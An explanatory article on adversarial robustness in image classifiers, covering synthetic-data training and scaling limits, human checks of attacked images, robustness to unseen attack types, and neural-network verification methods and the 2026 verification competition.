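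Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while training the same transformer for 1,000 epochs. With only real images, it correctly classified 77.16% of unaltered test images and 56.85% under a 40-step attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%, and with no real images it did nearly as well. The usual explanation is that better generators make better training images. The improvement from 2021 to 2023 in the table fits this, because half as many images gave a higher score. Huang and colleagues are less sure that image quality is the main factor, noting that synthetic images are also easier to classify than real ones.

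Progress since 2024 has been slower. Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% robust and 95.76% ordinary accuracy for a large vision transformer trained for 10,000 epochs. This would be the highest robust accuracy so far, but the April 2026 copy of RobustBench does not include it. Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model during training, pushing the classifier's internal representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original. This lengthened CIFAR training by only about 4% and raised a smaller transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%, with a similar gain in ordinary accuracy. Both teams ran AutoAttack on their own models, so these figures still need independent checks.

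Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the best RobustBench entry reaches 42.66%, and Wu, Song and colleagues report 44.07%. For ImageNet, researchers halve the limit to 4/255. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that Swin, a family of transformers, was the most robust at that time. Huang and colleagues' best ImageNet model, a mid-sized convolutional network, reached 56.42% robust accuracy and 76.30% accuracy on unaltered images.

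### How far more computing power could go

To see whether scale alone would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its data. With N parameters and D images of perfect quality, one of the formulas is

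loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48.

They convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight line, roughly 1.26 − 0.75 × loss. However large N and D become, the loss stays above 0.48, so robust accuracy stays below about 90%. Accuracy approaches that limit slowly. Ten times as many parameters shrink the first term of the loss by a little over 40%, and ten times as many images shrink the second by about the same amount. The computation required grows with N × D, so doing both takes a hundred times as much.

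The limit depends on image quality. For one of the paper's best generators, the constant rises from 0.48 to 0.56, which puts the limit at about 84%.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computing budget, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which had 267 million. Applying the formulas with a bigger budget produced the 73.71% record.

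Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% and estimate that reaching it would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with perfect data. That many operations would take 25,000 top graphics processors 3,000 years, and is several hundred million times the number their best network used. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already found that extra computing power helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the top results exactly.

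The figure of 10^30 is too long an extrapolation from one family of networks to take literally. The ceiling is uncertain too. Bartoldson and colleagues have another formula that also fits the data well, and its constant of 0.52 converts in the same way to a ceiling of 87%. They think progress has to come from better architectures or training algorithms, which could change the curve. But the conclusion that current methods won't get close to 90% at any practical scale doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

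Model size seems to help more against input changes that are not optimised to cause errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested models on random perturbations, masks and corrupted images, and found that their average failure rate fell by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, largely regardless of how the models were trained.

### Attacked images that no longer show their label

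A ceiling below 100% could be an artefact of the formula, or it could mean that some attacked images no longer have a right answer. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the original images.

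People labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, about 25% worse than on the originals. One attack turned a horse into something people took for a dog. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of its four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

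If people classified correctly the other 7,371 images, which the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the scaling law. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive but may be partly luck. The raters were few and belonged to the research team. They also rated images designed to fool a particular network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool humans. The human average on valid images was bound to be high, because the raters' own answers decided which images were valid.

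The study shows that 100% accuracy is a poor target at 8/255. A network could reach it only by answering "horse" to pictures in which people see a dog. But 90% isn't necessarily the right target either, because the invalid images came from attacks on one network, and attacks on another would spoil different images. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that preserve the label.

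Most of the network's failures were on valid images. It got 1,902 of them wrong, and its score remains 17 points below the human average after the correction. Sharing mistakes with people is not evidence that robust networks see as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of robust ImageNet classifiers, concludes that robustness does not guarantee human-like categories.

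### Does robustness have to cost ordinary accuracy?

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues argued that accuracy and robustness can conflict however much data and computing power a developer has. According to the informal version of the theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for some data, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many features that are each only weakly related to the class, but any robust classifier has to ignore those features and accept lower accuracy.

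Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time. There are also 1,000 weak features, each equal to 0.1 times the class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature alone is barely better than guessing, but the noise mostly cancels in their average, whose sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2. When the class is +1, the attacker can move the average from around 0.1 to around −0.1, and the reverse when it is −1, so a classifier that relies on the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature is still right 90% of the time, with or without the attack. This robust classifier is almost ten points less accurate on ordinary inputs, and more data would not change that.

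*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) recounts that Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict in real classifiers to such features, which predict the class well but change under small perturbations.

The theorem shows that such data can exist, but not that photographs are an example. Nakkiran attributed the loss of accuracy to the networks rather than the data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) reports his explanation that robust classification needs a more complicated function than ordinary classification, so accuracy suffers when the available functions are too simple. Alternatively, robust training may just need more examples, in which case additional data should raise both accuracy and robustness.

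The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the last two explanations account for most of the loss. Between 2018 and 2024, the best robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points, while the leading networks' ordinary accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.68%. In Wu, Song and colleagues' mixing experiment, synthetic images alone recovered 17 points of ordinary accuracy, a loss one might otherwise have blamed on an unavoidable conflict. The human study also supports these explanations, since people could classify the readable images both before and after the attack.

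The best models still show some trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. RobustBench includes two systems that each combine an ordinary network with a robust one, which is apparently the 2023 network in the table above. They raise ordinary accuracy by about two points, to 95.19% and 95.23%, and lower robust accuracy by 1.0 and 2.6 points.

How much robust training still lowers accuracy on unaltered images depends on the comparison. Wu, Song and colleagues report 95.76%, which is higher than the 94.78% of RobustBench's ordinary network, but that network is older and was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinary classifiers now get close to 100% on CIFAR-10, and compared with them the loss would be about four points. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares each robust model on RobustBench with both the best ordinary classifiers and an ordinary model of the same architecture. The second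 comparison is fairer, but the robust model has often been trained on millions of synthetic images that the ordinary one has not seen.

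## Robustness to kinds of attack not seen in training

The robust accuracies in RobustBench's tables come from attacks that search the same kind of perturbation set the developers trained on. An attacker may use another kind. In the traffic-sign experiment, for example, training on faint changes gave little protection against stickers. Since 2019, researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well a defence works against other perturbation sets, and several training methods are designed to improve this.

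### What the defender knows

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, describe the problem as a game with two sets of attacks. The first contains every attack that may occur once the classifier is in use. The second, the defender's knowledge set, contains the attacks the defender may use when training and choosing a model. They count each type and strength separately, so L2 changes of up to 0.50 and L2 changes of up to 0.51 are two attacks. The two sets can be related in three ways:

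- With full knowledge, they are the same. Most research on adversarial training assumes this.
- With partial knowledge, they overlap, but some attacks that occur are missing from the knowledge set.
- With no knowledge, they have nothing in common. The defender might train on faint changes while every attacker uses patches.

Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for images, since attackers can both reuse old attacks and invent new ones. The defender wins the game if the model's error is at most a stated multiple of the lowest error any model of the same kind could achieve. The defender can therefore win without classifying every image correctly, which may be impossible against a strong attack.

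### Averages, worst cases and unions

There are several ways to combine accuracies against different attacks into one number. The average suits a defender who knows how often each attack will occur. The worst case is the accuracy against the single most damaging attack. If the attacker can choose a different attack for each image, the relevant figure is the union accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right under every attack.

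Suppose two attacks each leave a classifier with 50% accuracy on 100 images. If both cause errors on the same 50 images, the union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under every attack) is 50%. If they cause errors on different halves of the images, it is 0%. In both cases, the average accuracy across the two attacks and the lowest accuracy under either one are 50%. The range can be wider with more attacks. Nine attacks that each leave 90% accuracy can together leave anything from 10% to 90%.

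Raw accuracies are also hard to compare across attacks, because some attacks are harder to resist than others. Dai and colleagues therefore use a competitiveness ratio:

ratio = 100 × (the model's accuracy against the attack) / (the best achievable accuracy against it).

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy against each attack, so the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a small network, trained on that attack is used instead. Suppose a model gets 60% accuracy against a colour shift, and the ResNet-18 trained on colour shifts gets 75%. The model's ratio is 80%. If the model gets 12% against a warping attack, and the ResNet-18 trained on that attack gets 60%, the ratio is 20%. Across these two attacks, the average ratio is 50% and the worst-case ratio is 20%. A larger model can score above 100% because ResNet-18 is small.

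### ImageNet-UA

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built ImageNet-UA, a set of attacks that developers are supposed to keep out of training. In most of them, the attacker adjusts the settings of a visual effect instead of changing pixels directly. If A(x, δ) is the image x after an effect with settings δ, the perturbation set is

{A(x, δ) : size of δ ≤ ε},

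and projected gradient descent searches the settings as it would search pixels. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the intensity and direction of simulated snowflakes. Random versions of the new effects barely affected classifiers, but optimised ones caused confident errors, even though the optimised snow was lighter than the random snow.

The original benchmark had six held-out attacks: snow, fog, a textured noise pattern, changes made in an image's compressed form, elastic warping, and changes with a limited L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes). For each attack, Kang and colleagues added up a model's accuracy at six strengths and divided by the total for networks trained against that attack. This score is a forerunner of the competitiveness ratio. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The last three columns give scores out of roughly 100,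 not accuracies.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L-infinity score | L2 score | Mean score, six held-out attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, limit of 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, limit of 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, best limit | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity and L2 together, best limits | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

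Adversarial training gave useful protection against attacks not seen in training. The best L2-trained network scored more than three times as high as the undefended one on the held-out attacks, and did better on all of them except fog. But networks trained against a particular attack did much better on it, scoring above 80 and often above 90.

The two L-infinity rows are more worrying, because raising the limit from 4 to 32 improved the L-infinity score by 16 points but lowered the held-out score by more than 10. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have mistaken this for progress. The scores probably overstate every network's robustness, since each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any error at all.

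Training without attacks also helped. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of edited images, raised the held-out score of another ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

A later revision of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, replaced the test with one that uses eight main attacks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The new score is the plain average accuracy at medium strength, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%. The best L2-trained version scored 13.9%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 56.1%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary model.

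The highest score in the revision was 27.7%, for DINOv2, which learned from a huge image collection without adversarial training. Another large modern network scored 19.2%, although an L-infinity attack at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. A model can evidently score fairly well here without resisting small pixel changes. Such resistance does seem to help, since a vision transformer with L-infinity training scored 25.8%, close to the top. These scores are averages, and accuracy can be much lower against individual attacks. DINOv2 kept 46.2% accuracy against an attack that overlays coloured polygons but only 14.2% against snow, so its union accuracy is at most 14.2%.

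### Training on several perturbation sets at once

The most direct way to widen a defence is to put more attacks into the knowledge set. With perturbation sets S₁ to Sₖ, the training problem becomes

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over i of max over x′ in Sᵢ(x) of L(f(x′), y) ].

At each step, the developer searches each set separately for an altered image and updates the network on the one with the largest loss. The computation needed for the searches grows with the number of sets.

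In Kang and colleagues' experiment, training on L-infinity and L2 attacks together took twice the computing power of training on L2 alone and raised the held-out score from 50.7 to 50.9. Adding L-infinity to L1 training lowered scores compared with L1 training alone at the same limit, and training on L-infinity and elastic warping together never scored as high as training on warping alone at a moderate limit.

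Madaan and colleagues use a more elaborate method, which trains a second network to generate the perturbations for a union of L1, L2 and L-infinity sets. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark and reported a score of 51.1%, compared with 21.4% for the best network trained on a single norm. That gain looks overstated, because elsewhere in the paper networks of the same design score 41.5% with ordinary L-infinity training and 45.8% with ordinary L2 training. The real improvement may be closer to five points.

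### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Joint training may work poorly because the optimisation is hard, but sometimes no classifier can resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a toy model in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Their model resembles the one Tsipras and colleagues used to study the conflict between accuracy and robustness, so the earlier example with classes +1 and −1 can illustrate it. That example has one strong feature that matches the class 90% of the time and 1,000 weak, noisy features, each centred on 0.1 times the class.

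Suppose one attacker can again shift every feature by up to 0.2, an L-infinity limit. As before, this leaves 90% accuracy for a classifier that uses only the strong feature and 0.1% for one that averages the weak features. A second attacker can make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2, an L1 limit, and the results are reversed:

- Against the classifier that uses the strong feature, the second attacker spends the whole budget on moving that feature from +1 to −1 or back, and accuracy falls to 0%.
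- The classifier that averages the weak features keeps 99.9%, because the second attacker can move the average by only 0.002.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. If the first attacker lowers every weak feature of an input from class +1 by 0.2, the weak features are then centred on −0.1, and the strong feature is still +1 nine times out of ten. If the second attacker flips the strong feature of an input from class −1, that feature is also +1 nine times out of ten, and the weak features are still centred on −0.1. The two altered inputs have the same distribution, so no classifier can distinguish between the classes. A classifier that outputs +1 for 70% of these inputs will be right about 70% of those from class +1 and 30% of those from class −1.

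The same argument works with the classes swapped. A classifier's accuracies against the two attackers therefore add up to at most 100%, and its union accuracy is at most 50%. More data or a larger network would not raise these limits.

Whether photographs behave like this depends on the pair of attacks. L-infinity and L2 are largely compatible in Kang and colleagues' results, where one network trained against both scored above 80 on each. Elastic warping and L-infinity seem to conflict more. But people recognise slightly warped pictures as easily as slightly noisy ones, which suggests that this conflict comes from the networks or the training rather than the images.

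### Perceptual distance in place of pixel norms

A developer can try to define one large set that contains most attacks instead of listing them individually. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi did this in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They wanted the set to include every change that people would consider small, which pixel norms measure poorly, so they used LPIPS, a distance that compares the internal states an image classifier computes for two pictures. Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training whose perturbation set contains every image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image and d is the LPIPS distance.

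Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) report in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the resulting networks resisted L-infinity and L2 changes, recolouring and small spatial distortions, but note that the LPIPS attack was the strongest one tested and that its perturbation set contains a large part of the others'. Training had therefore already covered much of what these nominally new attacks do. On Kaufmann and colleagues' harder test, which used 100 ImageNet classes, perceptual training scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on a pixel norm.

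Networks trained with this method have had low accuracy on unaltered images, about 72% on CIFAR-10 in the comparison below. The distance is also computed by a neural network, which has weaknesses of its own. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) mentions later work that found such weaknesses in LPIPS and trained networks with a modified distance.

### Penalising features that vary

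Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal asked when training on one set, S, should protect against a larger set, T, that contains it. They divide a network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier that turns the features into scores. The variation of h over a set N is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

V(h, N) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ].

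If the final classifier magnifies differences by at most σ, and the loss magnifies them by at most ρ, then

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T).

The worst version of an image in S and the worst version in T both belong to T, so their features are no further apart than the maximum in the definition. The final classifier and the loss multiply that distance by at most σ and ρ respectively. With σ = 2, ρ = 1 and a variation of 0.1, an attacker who moves from S to T can raise the loss by at most 0.2.

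A developer who doesn't know T cannot measure V(h, T). Variation regularisation therefore penalises the variation over the known set:

training loss = adversarial loss + λ × V(h, S),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. This lowers the bound only if features that are steady over S are also fairly steady over T. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal make that an explicit condition, and nobody can check it in advance for an attack that does not yet exist.

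In experiments, adding the method to perceptual training improved accuracy against LPIPS attacks by 21%. In Kaufmann and colleagues' test on 100 ImageNet classes, the combination scored 29.5%, 3.3 points more than perceptual training alone. In principle, each training step needs an extra search for the two most different versions of every image. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* notes that stronger regularisation improves robustness to new attacks but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and that there is still little theory about when such robustness should carry over.

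### Sixteen defences against 180 attacks

MultiRobustBench put these methods on one scale in 2023. Dai and colleagues ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 defended CIFAR-10 models. The types were L1, L2 and L-infinity changes, colour shifts, two kinds of spatial distortion, two attacks on the compressed image, and the LPIPS attack. No model had trained on all of them, and the perceptually trained ones knew the most, 11.6% of the 180. These were the top three in each ranking:

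| Ranking | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Competitiveness ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Generated noise for three norms, extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average | L2 with a million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average | Generated noise for three norms | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case | Perceptual with variation regularisation | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case | Perceptual | 71.58% | 3.04 |
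| Worst case | Regularisation of activation patterns, no attacks | 72.14% | 2.47 |

The average ratios are respectable, but extra data may account for much of the apparent advantage of training on several norms. Plain L2 training with synthetic images came within about two points of the top score and had higher ordinary accuracy.

The worst-case ratios are very low. The best model's ratio of 3.30 means that some attack cut its accuracy to 3.3% or less. A program that answered "cat" to every CIFAR-10 picture would be right 10% of the time under any attack, so its worst-case ratio would be at least 10, higher than that of any model tested. These ratios reflect only the worst single attack on each model, and union accuracy can be no higher than accuracy under that attack.

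Spatial distortions did the most damage. The best model against elastic warping had an average ratio of 38.48, and the best against the other spatial distortion had 50.35. Neither model ranked in the top three on average over all attacks.

Some remedies that work within a single perturbation set did not carry over to unseen attacks. Dai and colleagues trained ResNets of four sizes with the perceptual method and found that the two smaller ones generally had higher ratios than the two larger ones. They suspect that larger networks overfit to the attacks used in training. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case one, because it reduced resistance to elastic warping while improving resistance to every other attack. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio and left the worst-case one roughly unchanged.

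### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

All the CIFAR-10 models in that comparison are small by current standards. Many developers now fine-tune a network that someone else has pretrained on a large image collection, using their own, much smaller dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested how the choices in that process affect robustness to other attacks. It covered 1,440 classifiers, trained from 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters on six datasets with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. It compared plain adversarial training with TRADES, and three ways of fine-tuning: all parameters for 50 epochs, all parameters for five epochs, or only the last layer for 50 epochs.

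The researchers trained every classifier only against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. They then made 7,200 accuracy measurements across five conditions: unaltered images, the same L-infinity attack, an L2 attack, an L1 attack, and common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. For each configuration, they report the sum of its accuracies over the five conditions and six datasets, so dividing by 30 gives the average. The table shows these averages for full fine-tuning over 50 epochs.

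| Configuration | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Best overall: large convolutional network, TRADES | 66.0% |
| The same network, plain adversarial training | 53.3% |
| Best mixture of convolution and attention | 62.9% |
| Best network based on attention alone | 60.2% |
| Best network that was already adversarially pretrained | 55.4% |
| Best with 25–30 million parameters | 55.0% |
| Best with 5–10 million parameters | 52.8% |
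| Worst overall | 9.1% |

The choice of loss made a difference of almost 13 points for the best network, about the same as the gap between the best large and best small networks. Larger networks did better here, unlike in the MultiRobustBench experiments. The settings differ in many ways, but pretraining may keep large networks from overfitting to one attack.

The amount of computation mattered even more. With only five epochs, the best average was 25.8%, and training only the last layer gave about 30%. Adversarially pretrained networks ranked highest in both of these less compute-intensive settings. With 50 epochs, networks pretrained in the ordinary way on a large labelled collection did better.

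These averages overstate how well the training carried over to new attacks, because two of the five conditions, unaltered images and the L-infinity attack, were not new. The study also ranked the 80 configurations in the 50-epoch setting under each condition and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.795 (1 would mean identical rankings), with 0.850 among large networks and 0.611 among small ones. A configuration that does well under one condition therefore tends to do well under the others, which helps in choosing between models. But the configurations ranged from barely working to good, and a badly trained network does poorly on everything, which alone would produce a high correlation. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy even the best network loses when the attack changes. On two of the datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images classified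 by land use, the best configurations stayed above 80% accuracy under all five conditions.

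## Proving robustness by bounding a network's outputs

To rule out attacks that nobody has tried yet, a developer has to prove something about every input in the perturbation set at once. For a classifier that gives each class a score, the usual aim is to prove that the correct class keeps the highest score throughout the set. If x is the original input, y its class and S(x) the perturbation set, the question is whether

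min over x′ in S(x) of [score of y at x′ − score of i at x′] > 0

for every wrong class i. The difference in brackets is called the margin. With ten classes there are nine such minima, and all nine have to be positive.

A program that tries to answer this question is a verifier. A sound verifier never reports a proof when the set contains an error. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that complete verification is slow because finding the exact minimum is NP-complete. No known method is fast in every case, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers instead calculate a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the network is robust around x, but if it is negative, the network may or may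 not be robust there.

### Interval bounds, worked by hand

Interval bound propagation is the incomplete method that needs the least computation. It works through the network layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units. Each unit is a ReLU, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

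h1 = relu(x1 − x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

margin = h1 + h2 − 0.5.

At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, both units output 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1.

1. x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x1 − x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. x1 + x2 − 1 is at least 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 and at most 0.7, so h2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
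4. The margin is at least 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1.

The bound is positive, which proves robustness. It is lower than the true minimum of 0.3 because step 2 assumes that x2 is 0.6 and step 3 assumes that it is 0.4, and no single input can have both values.

If the attacker can move each input by up to 0.15, each unit's lower limit falls to 0.2 and the bound becomes 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. The proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.2. If the attacker can move each input by up to ε, the interval bound is 0.5 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 0.5 − 2ε for ε up to 0.25. Intervals can therefore prove robustness only for ε below 0.125, half the true threshold of 0.25. The error tends to grow in deeper networks, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

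### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each number depends on the inputs. In the example with a limit of 0.15, the value entering each unit lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Both values are always positive, so the ReLUs pass them on unchanged, and

margin = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5 = 2x1 − 1.5.

The two x2 terms cancel. The lowest value is at x1 = 0.85, which gives 0.2, the true minimum.

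The method loses precision when the value entering a unit can be positive or negative. It then replaces the bent ReLU curve with a straight line below it and another above it. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and

margin = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) + 0.1.

The true minimum is 0.1. For a lower bound on the margin, the verifier needs a line below the first ReLU and a line above the second. The second ReLU outputs 0 at x = −1 and 0.5 at x = 1, so the line 0.25x + 0.25 lies above it. For the first ReLU, any line *a*x with *a* between 0 and 1 will do, and the best choice here is 0.25x. The bound is

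0.25x − (0.25x + 0.25) + 0.1 = −0.15.

No other pair of lines gives a higher bound, so this proof fails even though the margin never drops below 0.1.

### Splitting a problem into cases

A verifier can fix the last proof by treating negative and positive x separately. If x is at most 0, both ReLUs output 0 and the margin is 0.1. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs x. The line bounding the second ReLU from above only has to cover the range from 0 to 1, so 0.5x is enough, and the margin is at least x − 0.5x + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust on the whole range.

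Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier calculates a bound for each case, discards the case if the bound is positive, and stops if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the case again, either by fixing whether another ReLU is on or off or by cutting an input's range in two. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and the verifier can calculate the minimum exactly. With *n* undecided ReLUs there are up to 2^*n* cases, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. The method is practical only when good bounds eliminate most cases early.

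Verifiers have improved greatly. According to Goodfellow and Papernot, the first one handled a single hidden layer with fewer than a dozen units. In 2017 a solver called Reluplex handled much larger networks. It used linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, and exploited the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Its best-known test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. At the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a time limit of 116 seconds per question.

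One of the three, α,β-CROWN, was the overall winner. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The α in its name refers to the slopes of the lines, such as *a* in the example above, which it adjusts to raise the bound. The β refers to how it includes the conditions from each split, such as "this ReLU is off", in the bound calculation. It can also add cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bound further.

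### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The competition has run every year since 2020. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

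On the main track's 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of these benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters | Input dimensions | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
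| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

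A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, but some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and were much harder, even though their designers had kept them shallow and narrow to make verification easier and allowed changes of only 1/255. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, but tools found counterexamples to 36 of them.

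The 94% figure does not predict how a verifier would do on a new network. The sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the questions, and without them the figure is 91%. Tool developers tune their programs to the benchmarks, and the winning team proposed seven of the 24. However, designers removed the easiest questions from several of the image benchmarks. A deliberately simple tool, which runs projected gradient descent and then calculates linear bounds without any splitting, settled 1,551 questions. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, so most of the benefit of branch and bound is in proofs.

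### Can the proofs themselves be wrong?

A sound method gives no guarantee if the program implementing it has a bug. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. NeuralSAT, another well-known tool, had 94 such answers.

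A false proof is penalized only if someone can produce a counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. ACT got full points because no rival tool produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its transformer result may be an advance, but it needs an independent check.

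The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions without a penalty. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. As verifiers become quicker to write, being able to check their output matters more. Several research groups are working on verifiers that write out each proof for a separate program to check, and Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition.

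Most verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the network as it runs. The competition's organisers run each proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment and concede that a borderline case might come out differently in another. PyRAT, which came third, can account for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for fully connected networks with eight to twelve hidden layers.

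### Training networks that verifiers can handle

Verifiers do badly on adversarially trained networks, even when those networks withstand every known attack. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10. It kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images, but it could not prove the network robust on any of them.

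Certified training makes proofs easier by including the verifier's bounds in the training loss. In its original form, the developer calculates the lowest margins that interval bounds allow and trains the network to raise them. The interval loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss, whereas a loss based on an attack can be, because the bad input the attack finds may not be the worst one.

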